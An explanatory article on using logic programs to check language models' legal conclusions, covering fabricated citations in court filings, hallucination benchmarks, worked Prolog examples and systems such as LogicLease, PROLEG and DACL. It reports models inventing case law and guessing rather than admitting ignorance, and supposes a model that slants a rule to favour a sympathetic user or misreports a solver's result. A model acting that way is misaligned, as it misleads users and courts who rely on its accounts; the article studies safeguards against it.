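# Logic programs as a check on language models' legal conclusions

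## Background: invented legal claims and how a logic program reaches a conclusion

A legal hallucination is a legal claim that a language model has fabricated, or that the cited source or the given facts do not support. One proposed safeguard splits the work between a language model and a logic program, which is a set of facts and if-then rules. The model turns the written account of a case into formal facts, a step called fact extraction. The program encodes the statute as rules, and a solver works out what follows from those rules and facts. The alternative is direct answering, where the model reads both the law and the case and states the conclusion itself. Researchers disagree about how much of the work the program should take over. Their disagreement depends on what goes wrong in legal answers now and on what a solver does with a rule and a fact.

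### Three kinds of legal hallucination

The best-known kind of invented legal claim is an authority that does not exist. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Statutes can be fictitious too. In November 2025, a tribunal in British Columbia found that a lawyer had cited a nonexistent "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists the decision in his database of such cases. Fictitious cases are also the easiest hallucinations to catch. The Free Law Project, the US non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million on file and flags the ones it cannot find.

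Such a lookup does not help when the authority is real but does not support the claim. The plaintiffs' brief in a Delaware dispute over legal fees cited a genuine decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the idea that fiduciaries' personal finances nearly always align with those of the companies they serve. The judge, Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found no such claim in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. The plaintiffs' lawyers had already corrected the brief once by deleting the quotation marks around invented quotations, but they had left the legal claims in place. Fabricated and misrepresented authorities often appear in the same filing. For a UK immigration case of November 2025, Charlotin lists one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones.

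A conclusion can also go beyond the facts of the case. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Most examples are less obvious. Suppose a tenant writes that her landlord has kept her deposit, and a model answers that the landlord has broken the law by missing a 30-day deadline to return it. The statute may be real and the model's reading of it correct, but the tenant never said when she moved out, so her message doesn't establish that the deadline has passed.

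Lawyers could reasonably disagree about how strictly to police this last kind. *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (Wang and Gilpin, 2026) re-examined ContractNLI, a set of contract passages paired with statements that legally trained annotators had marked as following from the passage, contradicting it, or neither. Under a strict logical test, a substantial proportion of the labels changed, mostly from "follows" to "neither", because the annotators had relied on legal background that the contract did not contain. Wang and Gilpin accept that a lawyer may reasonably supply the missing assumption, so they do not count the original labels as mistakes. They object to models that supply it without saying so and present the result as if the text alone supported it.

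### How often it happens

On 10 October 2026 Charlotin's database held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Less than ten months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the total at about 712. Most of the US entries, 885, concern people who represented themselves. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases that same month.

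Penalties vary widely. Among the US lawyer entries that record a sum, Vaquill found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of just over $110,000. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain. In the Delaware case, Will ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to pay $2,500 (Bureau of AI, *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*). *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) dates the decision to 13 November 2026 and adds that this lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. In a harsher case, a New York federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions over false AI citations and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

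The database shows how much courts are noticing, but error rates have to come from tests because nobody knows how many filings with AI-written passages went unchallenged. Dahl and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test in *Large Legal Fictions*, asking GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 about US federal court decisions. One task was to state how a court had disposed of an appeal, such as by affirming or reversing the decision below. GPT-4 was wrong on about 40% of Supreme Court cases and 49% of cases from the courts of appeals, where a coin toss would be wrong on half. GPT-4 did worse at describing the factual background of a case. It hallucinated on at least 46% of Supreme Court cases and 75% of appeals court cases, and the other three models on between 67% and 95%, depending on the court.

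Those models answered from memory. Commercial legal research tools retrieve documents first and write the answer from them, which helps somewhat. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested leading tools of this type and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites these figures as evidence that retrieval does not solve the problem.

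Later measurements cover longer pieces of writing. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked every statute and precedent that models mentioned in their exam essays, and marked 66.9% of the precedents as hallucinated but only 14.8% of the statutes. Under the same style of prompt, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated 22.8% of its mentions, compared with 10.2% for the older GPT-4o and 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, so better general reasoning did not bring more reliable citation in that group. All three models are now old. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey of briefs written by newer models, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside, or conceded points their client had no need to give up.

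An invented citation is often a guess presented as an answer, and current models differ widely in how readily they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises wrong guesses. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those to which it does not know the answer. The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, the testing firm behind the benchmark, reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

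Each percentage covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% applies to the remaining 42%, which works out at between four and five wrong answers per hundred questions. The figures are not specific to law, which was one of six subject areas in the original test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the models also worked without tools, whereas a legal product would normally give them the statute. The figures do show that a leading model of late 2026 may still guess on more than half of the questions it cannot answer correctly.

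### One deposit rule in Prolog

Giving a model the right statute prevents much of the invented law, but the conclusion must still be derived from the statute and the facts. A logic program can do this mechanically. Most systems in this field use Prolog, a programming language with roots in first-order logic. A programmer writes facts and rules and then poses a query, and the engine works backwards from the query, looking for a proof (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*).

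Take an invented tenancy statute. Section 12(1) requires a landlord to return the deposit when the tenancy ends. Section 12(2) makes an exception: the landlord may keep the deposit if the tenant owes rent. Ana rented a flat from Ben, paid him a deposit of $900 and has moved out. In Prolog the case and the statute look like this:

```
:- dynamic owes_rent/2.

% Facts of the case
paid_deposit(ana, ben, 900).
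tenancy_ended(ana, ben).

% Section 12(1)
must_return(Landlord, Tenant, Amount, 'section 12(1)') :-
    paid_deposit(Tenant, Landlord, Amount),
    tenancy_ended(Tenant, Landlord),
    \+ may_keep(Landlord, Tenant).

% Section 12(2)
may_keep(Landlord, Tenant) :-
    owes_rent(Tenant, Landlord).
```

The sign `:-` inside a rule means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and `\+` means "the engine cannot prove that". Words with a capital letter are variables, which stand for any person or sum. The first line only warns the engine that a case may contain no facts about unpaid rent; without it, some Prolog engines would stop with an error. A query that asks who must return what to Ana, and under which provision, reads:

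```
?- must_return(Landlord, ana, Amount, Source).
```

The search then runs as follows.

1. The engine looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the query. The rule for section 12(1) does, once `Tenant` stands for `ana`. The engine now has three conditions to prove.
2. The condition `paid_deposit(ana, Landlord, Amount)` matches the first fact, which fixes the landlord as `ben` and the amount as `900`.
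3. The condition `tenancy_ended(ana, ben)` matches the second fact exactly.
4. The last condition holds only if the engine cannot prove `may_keep(ben, ana)`. So it tries to. The rule for section 12(2) leads to `owes_rent(ana, ben)`, no such fact exists, the attempt fails, and the condition therefore holds.
5. Nothing remains to prove, and the engine prints the values it has found.

```
Landlord = ben, Amount = 900, Source = 'section 12(1)'.
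```

The engine prints "section 12(1)" because a programmer typed that label into the rule. It cannot produce the name of a statute that is nowhere in the program, and it cannot skip the rule's check for unpaid rent, but it would print a wrong section number if the programmer had typed one. Prolog by itself prints only the final values. To get a proof trace as well, which records the facts and rules behind the answer, a builder has to add code that stores each of them during the search.

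Step 4 relies on negation as failure, a convention under which Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. Ana's case does not state that her rent is fully paid, but the engine could not prove that she owed any, so it proceeded as if she owed none. If the line `owes_rent(ana, ben).` is added, the same query returns `false`. An extra premise can therefore remove a conclusion, which is impossible in ordinary logic. This is much of Prolog's appeal for legal rules, which tend to state a general duty and then make exceptions to it. The convention also fits the common arrangement in which whoever relies on an exception has to prove it.

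It fits less well when a fact is missing because nobody asked for it or because a language model failed to extract it. If Ana's letter mentions two months of arrears and the model leaves them out, the program will conclude that Ben must pay, with a correct statute label and a valid proof. The same happens if the model records the debt under another name, such as `rent_arrears(ana, ben)`, because no rule uses that term. The output `false` is also ambiguous, because the program returns it both when Ana owes rent, so that Ben has no duty to pay, and when the extracted facts omit that the tenancy has ended.

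A satisfiability solver such as Z3 looks for an assignment of values that makes every statement in a set true. It shows that a conclusion follows by finding that the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true. Wang and Gilpin applied this test to contracts. The solver does not treat unproved statements as false unless a programmer adds that default. With nothing on record about Ana's rent, it would find one consistent version of events in which she owes money and another in which she does not, so it could not establish whether Ben has a duty.

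### From case text to answer

In the example, a person wrote the facts by hand. Systems that combine language models with solvers automate that step. Generally, a user describes a case in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into facts such as `paid_deposit(ana, ben, 900)`. The solver applies the encoded rules to those facts, and the system returns the result to the user as an answer. Designs differ in which person or component writes the rules, which draws the conclusion and which words the final answer.

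The rules may be written by people, as they were for LogicLease, a system for New York rental law, or by a model. Jurayj and colleagues compare both approaches with direct answering on tax questions. In direct answering, the model receives the full text of the statutes, the facts of the case and the question, and calculates the tax itself. When the model writes the rules, it receives the same text but must write a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts, which the solver then runs. If the program fails to produce an answer in the right form, or runs for more than ten seconds, the system abstains and leaves the case to a person.

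In the third set-up, people have already translated the statutes into Prolog, and the model writes only the facts. Those facts must use the same vocabulary as the hand-written program, but the text of a tax case doesn't indicate which of several equally suitable vocabularies the programmers chose. Jurayj and colleagues therefore show the model five similar cases with their correct Prolog translations. To select them, a second language model ranks the other cases in the collection by how closely their logical structure resembles that of the new case.

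The solver, the language model, or both can be used to reach the conclusion, regardless of who wrote the rules. The solver's answer can be final, or it can be used to check an answer the model reached directly, with the system abstaining when the two disagree. The model can also decide alone, reading the encoded rules as text.

An unsupported claim can also enter when the solver's output is put into words. A fixed template can turn that output into "Ben must return $900 to Ana under section 12(1)" and cannot add anything. A language model would write a friendlier letter but might mention that Ben has 30 days to pay, which no rule or fact in the program supports.

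### The British Nationality Act program

Encoding a statute as a logic program is much older than language models. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot et al., 1986) translated a large part of the United Kingdom's 1981 nationality statute into Prolog rules. The opening provision shows why the Act suited this method. It is already an if-then rule with a short list of conditions: a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent is a British citizen or settled in the country. Because one condition is a parent's citizenship, the program may have to apply the citizenship rules to the parent before it can determine the child's citizenship.

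The Act has its own version of negation as failure. It treats a new-born infant found abandoned in the United Kingdom as meeting the conditions for citizenship "unless the contrary is shown".

In this program, the user supplied the facts. When the search reached a condition that no rule could settle, the program prompted the user to type in an answer. The user thus did what a language model does in the pipeline above, and could see the legal question while doing it. The user also had to decide whether conditions with open texture were met. The wording of these conditions, such as the "good character" that the Act requires for naturalisation, does not settle how they apply to a new case. Using a model to supply the answers saves the user from a long series of questions, but it also removes the person who would have noticed that a question was hard.

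### The SARA test set

Much of the evidence on whether the newer systems work comes from SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, which Holzenberger and colleagues published in 2020. It contains nine sections of the US federal tax code and 376 short cases that they wrote by hand. They edited the sections moderately to make them self-contained and unambiguous, then translated every section and case into Prolog. Jurayj and colleagues describe the translation as built around events. Each event in a case belongs to one of 61 types, and details such as who took part are attached to the event separately, so a case can omit a detail without breaking the format.

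In 276 of the cases, the task is to decide whether a given section applies. The answer is yes or no, so blind guessing will be right about half the time. In the other 100, the task is to calculate how much tax a person owes. Guessing works less well here, and a system that always answers zero dollars gets 5 of the 100 right. The reasoning is also harder, because a tax bill combines several overlapping rules with arithmetic, and one slip usually changes the total. Jurayj and colleagues use only the 100 calculations and accept an answer only if it matches the true figure to the nearest dollar.

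SARA's answer key comes from its hand-written Prolog, so a solver given the hand-written rules and facts gets every case right by construction. This makes SARA useful for testing fact extraction, because when the rules stay fixed, any wrong answer must come from the facts that the model wrote. However, SARA cannot reveal mistakes in the translation of the statutes, because the answer key would contain the same mistakes. Editing the statutes also removed the ambiguity that a tax lawyer meets in the real code.

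## The case for a hand-written program that alone decides

The most restrictive way to combine a language model with a solver is to use the model only to extract facts. People write the rules, the solver draws the conclusion, and the system reports it to the user in prewritten sentences. Ken Satoh, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, defended logic-based systems soon after the fake citations in *Mata v. Avianca* came to light. Satoh (2023) argued that generative AI joins up the words most likely to appear in a given context and performs no logical inference, so its output sounds plausible but contains many mistakes, and that symbolic AI keeps an advantage in legal reasoning.

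Language models have become much better at reasoning since then, which weakens any argument that relies on their being bad at it. The best argument for the hand-written program relies on what the design allows a model to do, so it applies equally to weak and strong models.

### What the design rules out

Suppose a lawyer and a programmer have encoded section 12 of the invented tenancy statute, and the model may supply only three kinds of fact: that a tenant paid a deposit, that a tenancy has ended, and that a tenant owes rent. The system tells Ana that Ben must return $900 only if this follows from the encoded rules and the extracted facts. The engine uses only the program's rules and never skips a condition, so the model cannot invent a rule or leave out the check for unpaid rent. Two tenants whose letters yield the same facts will get the same answer, even if one writes more sympathetically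 or has a name that a model associates with bad debts.

When a language model answers directly, a developer can only make such errors rarer and measure how many remain. The commercial research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated, even though they retrieved relevant documents. A system in which the program alone decides will not apply a rule the program does not contain, and nobody needs a test to establish this.

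This holds only if the model cannot write conclusions into the program, a condition builders could easily overlook. Prolog treats a fact as a rule without conditions. If the model could add any line, it might add `must_return(ben, ana, 5000, 'section 99').`, and the engine would then return a $5,000 debt under a nonexistent section as one of its answers. The builder has to limit the model to approved terms and discard everything else.

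Consistency is valuable in itself in law. Shozo Ota, who teaches law at Meiji University, surveyed people about their hopes and fears for AI in trials and discusses the results in *Understanding “Juris-Informatics”* (2022), an issue of the magazine NII Today. Respondents liked the prospect of decisions that no longer vary between courts and judges, but they worried that such trials would fail to adapt as society and its values change. Both reactions apply to a hand-written program, which follows the same rule until someone rewrites it.

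Rewriting a rule is at least technically simple. A programmer who finds a mistake can correct the line, and the program will apply the correction to every later case. When a developer uses a new prompt to correct a language model's reading of a statute, they have to test again whether the correction holds.

The system can still give a wrong answer. The model may misread, omit or invent a fact, or pick the wrong rule for the case. The people who wrote the rules may also have misstated the law or left some of it out.

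### LogicLease and the tenant in Albany

In *Logical Lease Litigation*, Sehgal and Liu (2025) applied this design to landlord-tenant disputes in New York State. They built their system, LogicLease, for people without legal training, who would have trouble noticing a wrong answer. They cite an estimate that as many as 90% of tenants facing eviction go to court without a lawyer.

In their example, a disabled tenant named David lives in a rent-stabilised apartment in Albany. His landlord, Ms Johnson, has started eviction proceedings on the ground of owner occupancy, meaning the owner wants to live there. No court has ruled yet.

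A Python script sends this description to LLaMA, Meta's language model, which Sehgal and Liu use without any extra training. Along with the description goes an instruction that lists the aspects of the case to extract. The model replies with attribute-value pairs, in which each attribute is a named slot and the value fills it. For David there are four:

| Attribute | Value | What it records |
|---|---|---|
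| `EvictionCause` | owner occupancy | The landlord's reason |
| `CourtRuling` | false | No court has ruled |
| `Executioner` | null | The description names nobody who is carrying out the eviction |
| `TenantCategory` | disabled | David belongs to a protected group |

The script stores the pairs and turns them into a Prolog query:

```
eviction(owner_occupancy, false, null, disabled)
```

The model's work ends here. Its output includes no conclusion about whether the eviction is lawful, and the query has no slot for one.

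The query also has no slot for rent stabilisation. A disabled tenant in an unregulated apartment would produce the same four values and get the same result, although Sehgal and Liu attribute David's strong position to both his stabilised rent and his disability. The promise to treat identical facts alike therefore means only that identical values get identical results, and whoever chooses the slots decides which differences between tenants can affect the result.

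LogicLease users who prefer not to rely on the model can instead answer questions through menus and text boxes. This makes LogicLease similar to the British Nationality Act program, in which the user supplied every fact.

Sehgal and Liu wrote the rules by hand in about 500 lines of Prolog, working from the *New York Renters' Rights Handbook*, a guide for tenants. The topics include lease validity, rent stabilisation, eviction and the condition of the home. For David's query, the engine applies the eviction rule.

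1. It runs the part of the program that holds general eviction law, which appears to print the legal statements at the start of the output.
2. It checks whether a court has ruled. The value is `false`, so it moves to the branch for cases without a ruling.
3. It checks the value for the person carrying out the eviction. `null` evidently passes, because the search continues.
4. It tries to prove that the tenant's category overrides the landlord's reason, and succeeds for a disabled tenant and owner occupancy. But the eviction rule requires the engine to find no such override, using the same `\+` sign that checked for Ana's unpaid rent. The query fails.

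Plain Prolog would now return only `false`, which would be as ambiguous for David as it was for Ana. LogicLease avoids this by printing sentences during the search. David reads nine general statements about eviction law, followed by the result: "Tenant is in protected category, eviction for owner occupancy unlawful." Whether that result matches New York law depends on whether the handbook is accurate and whether Sehgal and Liu read it correctly.

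### Why the wording needs the same protection

A programmer typed that last sentence into the program as a string, a fixed piece of text, and the engine prints it when the search reaches the rule it belongs to. LogicLease's stored strings matter as much to the guarantee as the reasoning in Prolog, because David reads only the sentences and never sees the proof. If a language model composed those sentences, a component that can invent law would have final control over everything he reads.

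For example, one of the nine statements is that a tenant can recover triple damages after an unlawful eviction. A model instructed to turn the list into a helpful letter might tell David to claim triple damages, although nobody has evicted him yet.

In *ALEXChat*, Billi, Parenti and colleagues (2025) at the University of Bologna added a chatbot to CrossJustice, a platform that uses Prolog to work out the rights of suspects and accused people under EU directives and the national laws that implement them. In the original platform, users select the facts of their case from a list. In ALEXChat, a language model extracts the facts from a conversation and explains the program's output, while Prolog still decides which rights apply. One design requirement was that all legal information come from the program's reasoning.

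The model made errors when it reported the program's output. Billi and colleagues found that it made significantly fewer after they separated the instructions for processing the output from those for talking to the user, but they give no error rate, and the change does not guarantee accurate reports. *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications* (2025), by the same researchers, describes an evaluation in which legal and IT experts read explanations of this kind and judge, among other things, whether the model has misrepresented the rules or left out facts of the case. A builder who uses stored strings instead of model-written explanations has to check each string only once.

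The Bologna group has a good reason for accepting the risk. People without legal training find the output of systems like CrossJustice hard to follow, and a stored sentence doesn't help a user who has a follow-up question or needs simpler words. A builder could show a model's explanation next to the stored sentence, but a user who didn't understand the stored sentence would struggle to notice where the explanation departed from it.

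### What ten test cases can show

Sehgal and Liu tested LogicLease on ten cases, some condensed from real cases and others invented. They shortened the texts considerably because their budget for calls to the language model was limited. LogicLease got all ten right and took 2.57 seconds per case on average. Nearly all of that time went on the call to the model, and the Prolog step took only about half a millisecond.

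Sehgal and Liu also tried ChatGPT and Gemini, which were wrong on three of the ten cases. One of the three was David's, where both chatbots' answers favoured the landlord.

Ten correct answers out of ten are weaker evidence than "100% accuracy" suggests. A system that is right 74% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting all ten cases right, so the lower limit on the true accuracy, at 95% confidence, is about 74%. To raise that limit to 95%, Sehgal and Liu would have needed 59 cases without a mistake.

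The comparison with the chatbots supports even less. LogicLease and the chatbots all answered seven of the cases correctly, so only the other three can distinguish the systems, and all three favoured LogicLease. If the systems were equally good, each of those three cases would be equally likely to favour either side, and all three would favour the same side a quarter of the time (2 × ½³ = 0.25). By convention, a difference is significant only if this probability, which comes from the exact paired test, is below 0.05. Reaching that threshold would have taken at least six such cases, all favouring the same side.

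Both calculations are also generous, because they treat the ten cases as a random sample of New York disputes. The people who selected, shortened and partly invented the cases had also written the rules, and they checked the answers against handbooks and online legal forums such as Reddit. The rules also came from a handbook, so this check could easily miss anything the handbook left out. David's story is also easy to extract facts from, because it contains the words "disabled" and "owner occupancy" and states that there is no court ruling. A real tenant is more likely to write that the landlord wants the flat for herself and that his back is too bad to move.

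The comparison is also limited because Sehgal and Liu do not report giving the chatbots the handbook. LogicLease may have done better because of the solver or simply because it had the relevant rules. They presented the work in October 2024, and the chatbots they used are now several generations old.

The guarantee follows from the design, so it would hold even if LogicLease had got only four cases right. The test bears on the extraction and the content of the rules, which the guarantee does not cover, but ten short cases are too few to show much about either.

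### PROLEG: hand-written rules on a larger scale

Satoh's own system, PROLEG, is much larger and older. It implements a theory that Japanese judges use to decide civil cases when the evidence leaves some facts unknown (Satoh et al., 2011, *PROLEG*). A judge must still rule when evidence is missing, so the theory assigns a default to each legal condition. The side that the default hurts has to prove otherwise or lose on that condition.

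Negation as failure works in much the same way, but Satoh found that lawyers had difficulty understanding it in Prolog. PROLEG therefore states the general rule first and lists its exceptions separately. In this notation, Ana's statute would read:

```
must_return(Landlord, Tenant, Amount, 'section 12(1)') <=
    paid_deposit(Tenant, Landlord, Amount),
    tenancy_ended(Tenant, Landlord).

exception(must_return(Landlord, Tenant, Amount, 'section 12(1)'),
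          may_keep(Landlord, Tenant)).

may_keep(Landlord, Tenant) <=
    owes_rent(Tenant, Landlord).
```

Satoh's slides, also titled *PROLEG*, show that PROLEG rules translate directly into ordinary Prolog, with each exception becoming a "cannot prove" condition in the rule. The two versions give the same answers. PROLEG's advantage is that a lawyer can read the rules and object to them, which matters when the rules alone determine the outcome.

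Exceptions can have exceptions. In Satoh's demonstration, Alice, a minor, buys a property from Bob and later cancels the contract. A minor's cancellation is an exception to the validity of a contract. But Bob had threatened Alice to make her cancel because he hoped to sell to someone else at a higher price. Duress is an exception to the cancellation, so the contract stands and Alice can demand the property.

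Satoh divides a civil case into three phases. The court first establishes what happened, then matches those events to legal categories, and finally applies the rules to reach a judgment. PROLEG covers only the third phase. NII Today illustrates the division with a tenant who sublet an apartment to a sister without the landlord's permission. The landlord may terminate the lease unless he consented or the subletting did not destroy the trust between him and the tenant. PROLEG finds no consent, applies the second exception and marks the termination as invalid. People had to settle the hard question, whether subletting to a sister destroys trust, before they could enter the facts.

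In this form, PROLEG did not use a language model. It attracted few lawyers because they had to enter the facts as code. "Users want AI to work like a vending machine," Satoh told the magazine, meaning that they want to type in a case in Japanese and receive a judgment. He therefore proposed adding a neural network to translate a written description into PROLEG facts, while the rules remained hand-written.

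That is the same division of labour as in LogicLease, but the model's task is harder. One of the facts in Alice's case is that Bob put her under duress. To produce that fact, a person or network must already have decided that his threat legally counts as duress, and that decision belongs to Satoh's second phase. *Beyond Logic Programming for Legal Reasoning* (Nguyen, Toni and colleagues, 2023) lists the steps of extraction for PROLEG as finding the article of law that fits the description, finding the relevant part of that article, and then filling in the facts it needs. If the model picks the wrong article, the program can still produce a valid proof, but the proof will answer a different legal question.

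Nguyen, Toni and colleagues also consider attaching a probability to each fact. In their toy example, a right arises between two friends unless they work together. The model assigns a 51% probability to Ken and Francesca being friends and a 73% probability to their working together. If the two are independent, the probability that the right arises is 0.51 × 0.27, or about 14%. A standard PROLEG program would treat both facts as true and conclude that there is no right, and its output would not show that the friendship was only 51% likely. In another of their options, a model reasons directly from the texts of the law and the case, without a program. They include it mainly as a baseline, because they expect its reasoning to be the hardest to interpret.

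By 2022, PROLEG contained about 2,500 rules from the Japanese civil code and Supreme Court decisions, mainly on contract law. Law graduates from the University of Tokyo checked them on the multiple-choice part of the national bar exams of 2009 to 2022. This is a better check than Sehgal and Liu's, because the questions come from outside the project and there are far more of them. But Satoh gives no score, and people translated the questions into PROLEG, so the exercise tested the rules but not a model's extraction.

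### LawGiBa and the cost of writing rules by hand

Satoh also worked on LawGiBa, a prototype legal assistant that gave the model a larger role. Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023), in *LawGiBa*, combined GPT with legal knowledge bases and Prolog to provide explanations for legal queries, and they describe the combination as an effective way to address hallucination. They present the system primarily as a demonstration. GPT still gives the legal advice, and they say the knowledge base and logic make that advice more accurate and reliable. This claim is weaker than the one for LogicLease. Better information can make a model invent less law, but only a design in which the model neither reaches the conclusion nor words it can prevent such invention entirely.

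The strict design takes a lot of work, because people have to write and maintain every rule. PROLEG's rule base took more than a decade to build and covers mainly one area of one country's law. The PROLEG community has begun to look to language models for help. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a customised version of ChatGPT-5 drafted rules for Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which sets out when an organisation may lawfully process personal data. Legal experts and PROLEG specialists reviewed the drafts and found, among other problems, that the rules on consent included a person's right to withdraw consent but omitted the requirement to ask for it in clear language.

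## The case for letting the model write the rules as well

In the GDPR experiment, a language model drafted the rules and specialists corrected them. A more ambitious approach makes the model the main author of the program. The solver still draws the conclusion, but people no longer turn the statute into code line by line.

The reason to let the model write the rules is that encoding them by hand is expensive. *PYTHEN* (2026), which presents a Python framework for legal rules, describes manual encoding as a significant bottleneck for rule-based legal AI. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) put the cost of Direct File, the US tax agency's own filing system, at $16 million and more than two years of work. Few areas of law attract that much money, and a program written for New York law doesn't help a tenant in Ohio.

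A model can draft a program for any statute or contract it can read, and the solver applies those rules exactly as it would apply hand-written ones. But this design loses the guarantee that hand-written rules provide, because the model can add a rule that the statute does not contain or leave one out. Much therefore depends on whether someone checks the translation before it is used to decide a case.

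### One translation, or one for every case

In a translate-once design, a model encodes section 12 of the invented tenancy statute before any tenant brings a case. A lawyer can read, correct and approve the rules, and the system applies the same rules to Ana and every tenant after her. In a per-case design, the model receives the statute together with Ana's letter and writes a program that contains both the rules and her facts. It encodes the rules again for the next tenant. The tax programs that models wrote for Jurayj and colleagues followed the per-case design.

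When the model writes the rules and facts together for each case, they are likely to share a vocabulary. If it records Ana's debt as `rent_arrears`, its rule will probably use `rent_arrears` too. The model can also skip provisions that have no bearing on the case, which helps with a long statute.

This approach has serious drawbacks for law. The program exists for only a few seconds, so no lawyer can review it. Two tenants with the same facts may get different rules, so the system loses the consistency that Ota's respondents liked. The model also has the facts in front of it when it writes the rule. If Ana's letter is moving and mentions her arrears only in passing, a model that leans towards helping her could leave out section 12(2), and the program would contain no sign of the omission.

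Translating the rules once gives a reviewer a single text to check, but any mistake in it carries over to every later case. Han and colleagues had models translate US tax forms into Lean, a programming language and proof checker, with one function for each computed box on a form. GPT-5.5's program for the 2024 tax year miscalculated the refund line, so it failed on every return with a refund due and got only 35% of the test returns right.

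### DACL: contracts translated once

The translate-once design is already in commercial use. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, describe a system that their company, Delos AI, runs on more than 150 commercial agreements. Claude 4.5 Sonnet translates each clause that calculates something, such as a price or an entitlement, into DACL (Deterministic Autonomous Contract Language), a format for such clauses. Software then tests each translation on invented cases, and a legal engineer checks it against the contract before anyone uses it.

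DACL has four types of clause:

- A procedure carries out steps in order, and each step can use the result of the one before.
- A logical clause tests conditions in a fixed order and returns the result for the first one that holds.
- A range clause looks up a number in a table of brackets. In one logistics contract, a diesel price between $4.10 and $4.199 leads to a fuel surcharge of 22%.
- A pricing formula does arithmetic.

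Each version of a clause has a start date, and every version except the latest has an end date. If the parties raise a rate in June, the model translates only the amended clause. The engine then prices a May shipment under the old version and a July shipment under the new one. The engine does not allow overlaps or gaps between versions.

When a query arrives, a small model, GPT-5 mini, picks the clauses that apply and passes them to the engine along with the facts. The engine returns a value and a record of its steps, and GPT-5 mini then writes the answer. GPT-5 mini could therefore misreport the result, a risk that LogicLease avoids by using stored sentences.

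Sójka and Kowalczyk tested DACL on 400 synthetic events, 100 for each of four agreements. They compared it with models that read the whole contract and answered directly. GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort performed best among those models.

| Agreement | DACL | GPT-5.2, answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| Health insurance | 100% | 91% |
| Energy supply | 100% | 99% |
| Municipal services | 100% | 95% |
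| Logistics | 98% | 46% |
| All four | 99.5% | 82.8% |

Most of the gap comes from one contract. GPT-5.2 made 69 mistakes, 54 of them on the logistics agreement, whose rates and surcharges branch into 76 possible outcomes. On the other three agreements it was right 95% of the time. The direct models rarely got the arithmetic wrong, but they often applied it to the wrong branch, for example by charging the rate for a lighter shipment. A solver seems to help most with rules that have many branches, and hardly at all with a single formula like the one in the energy contract.

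Both of DACL's errors came from GPT-5 mini. It chose the wrong clause for one query, and for another it called the engine without all the necessary facts.

The developer ran this test on its own proprietary contracts, so outsiders cannot repeat it. Lawyers and other experts interpreted each contract for the answer key, and programmers sensibly coded the key separately from the DACL version. But the test clauses came from contracts that the company was already processing and that had been through its required human review. The 99.5% therefore applies only to reviewed translations. Sójka and Kowalczyk give no error rate for the model's output before review, which a builder would need to know in order to do without the legal engineer.

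Translating a contract into rules is worthwhile when the rules are used repeatedly. DACL used about a tenth as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as GPT-5.2, which had to reread the contract for every event. The company handles about 1,000 billing events a month, fewer than seven per agreement, which is apparently enough to make the translation worthwhile. A tenant with one question about one lease would not benefit from this reuse. DACL also cannot express standards such as "reasonable care", so its results concern clauses that are already close to calculations.

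### NeSy-RAG: a module for each passage

A system can also translate the law one passage at a time and reuse the translations. *NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) does this for questions about rules on the UK government's website. A model turns each relevant passage into a small Prolog module, then writes a new query for each question. Because every rule stays in the module for its passage, a user can trace each rule to its source. When the search reaches a fact that only the user knows, the program prompts the user for it, much as the British Nationality Act program did.

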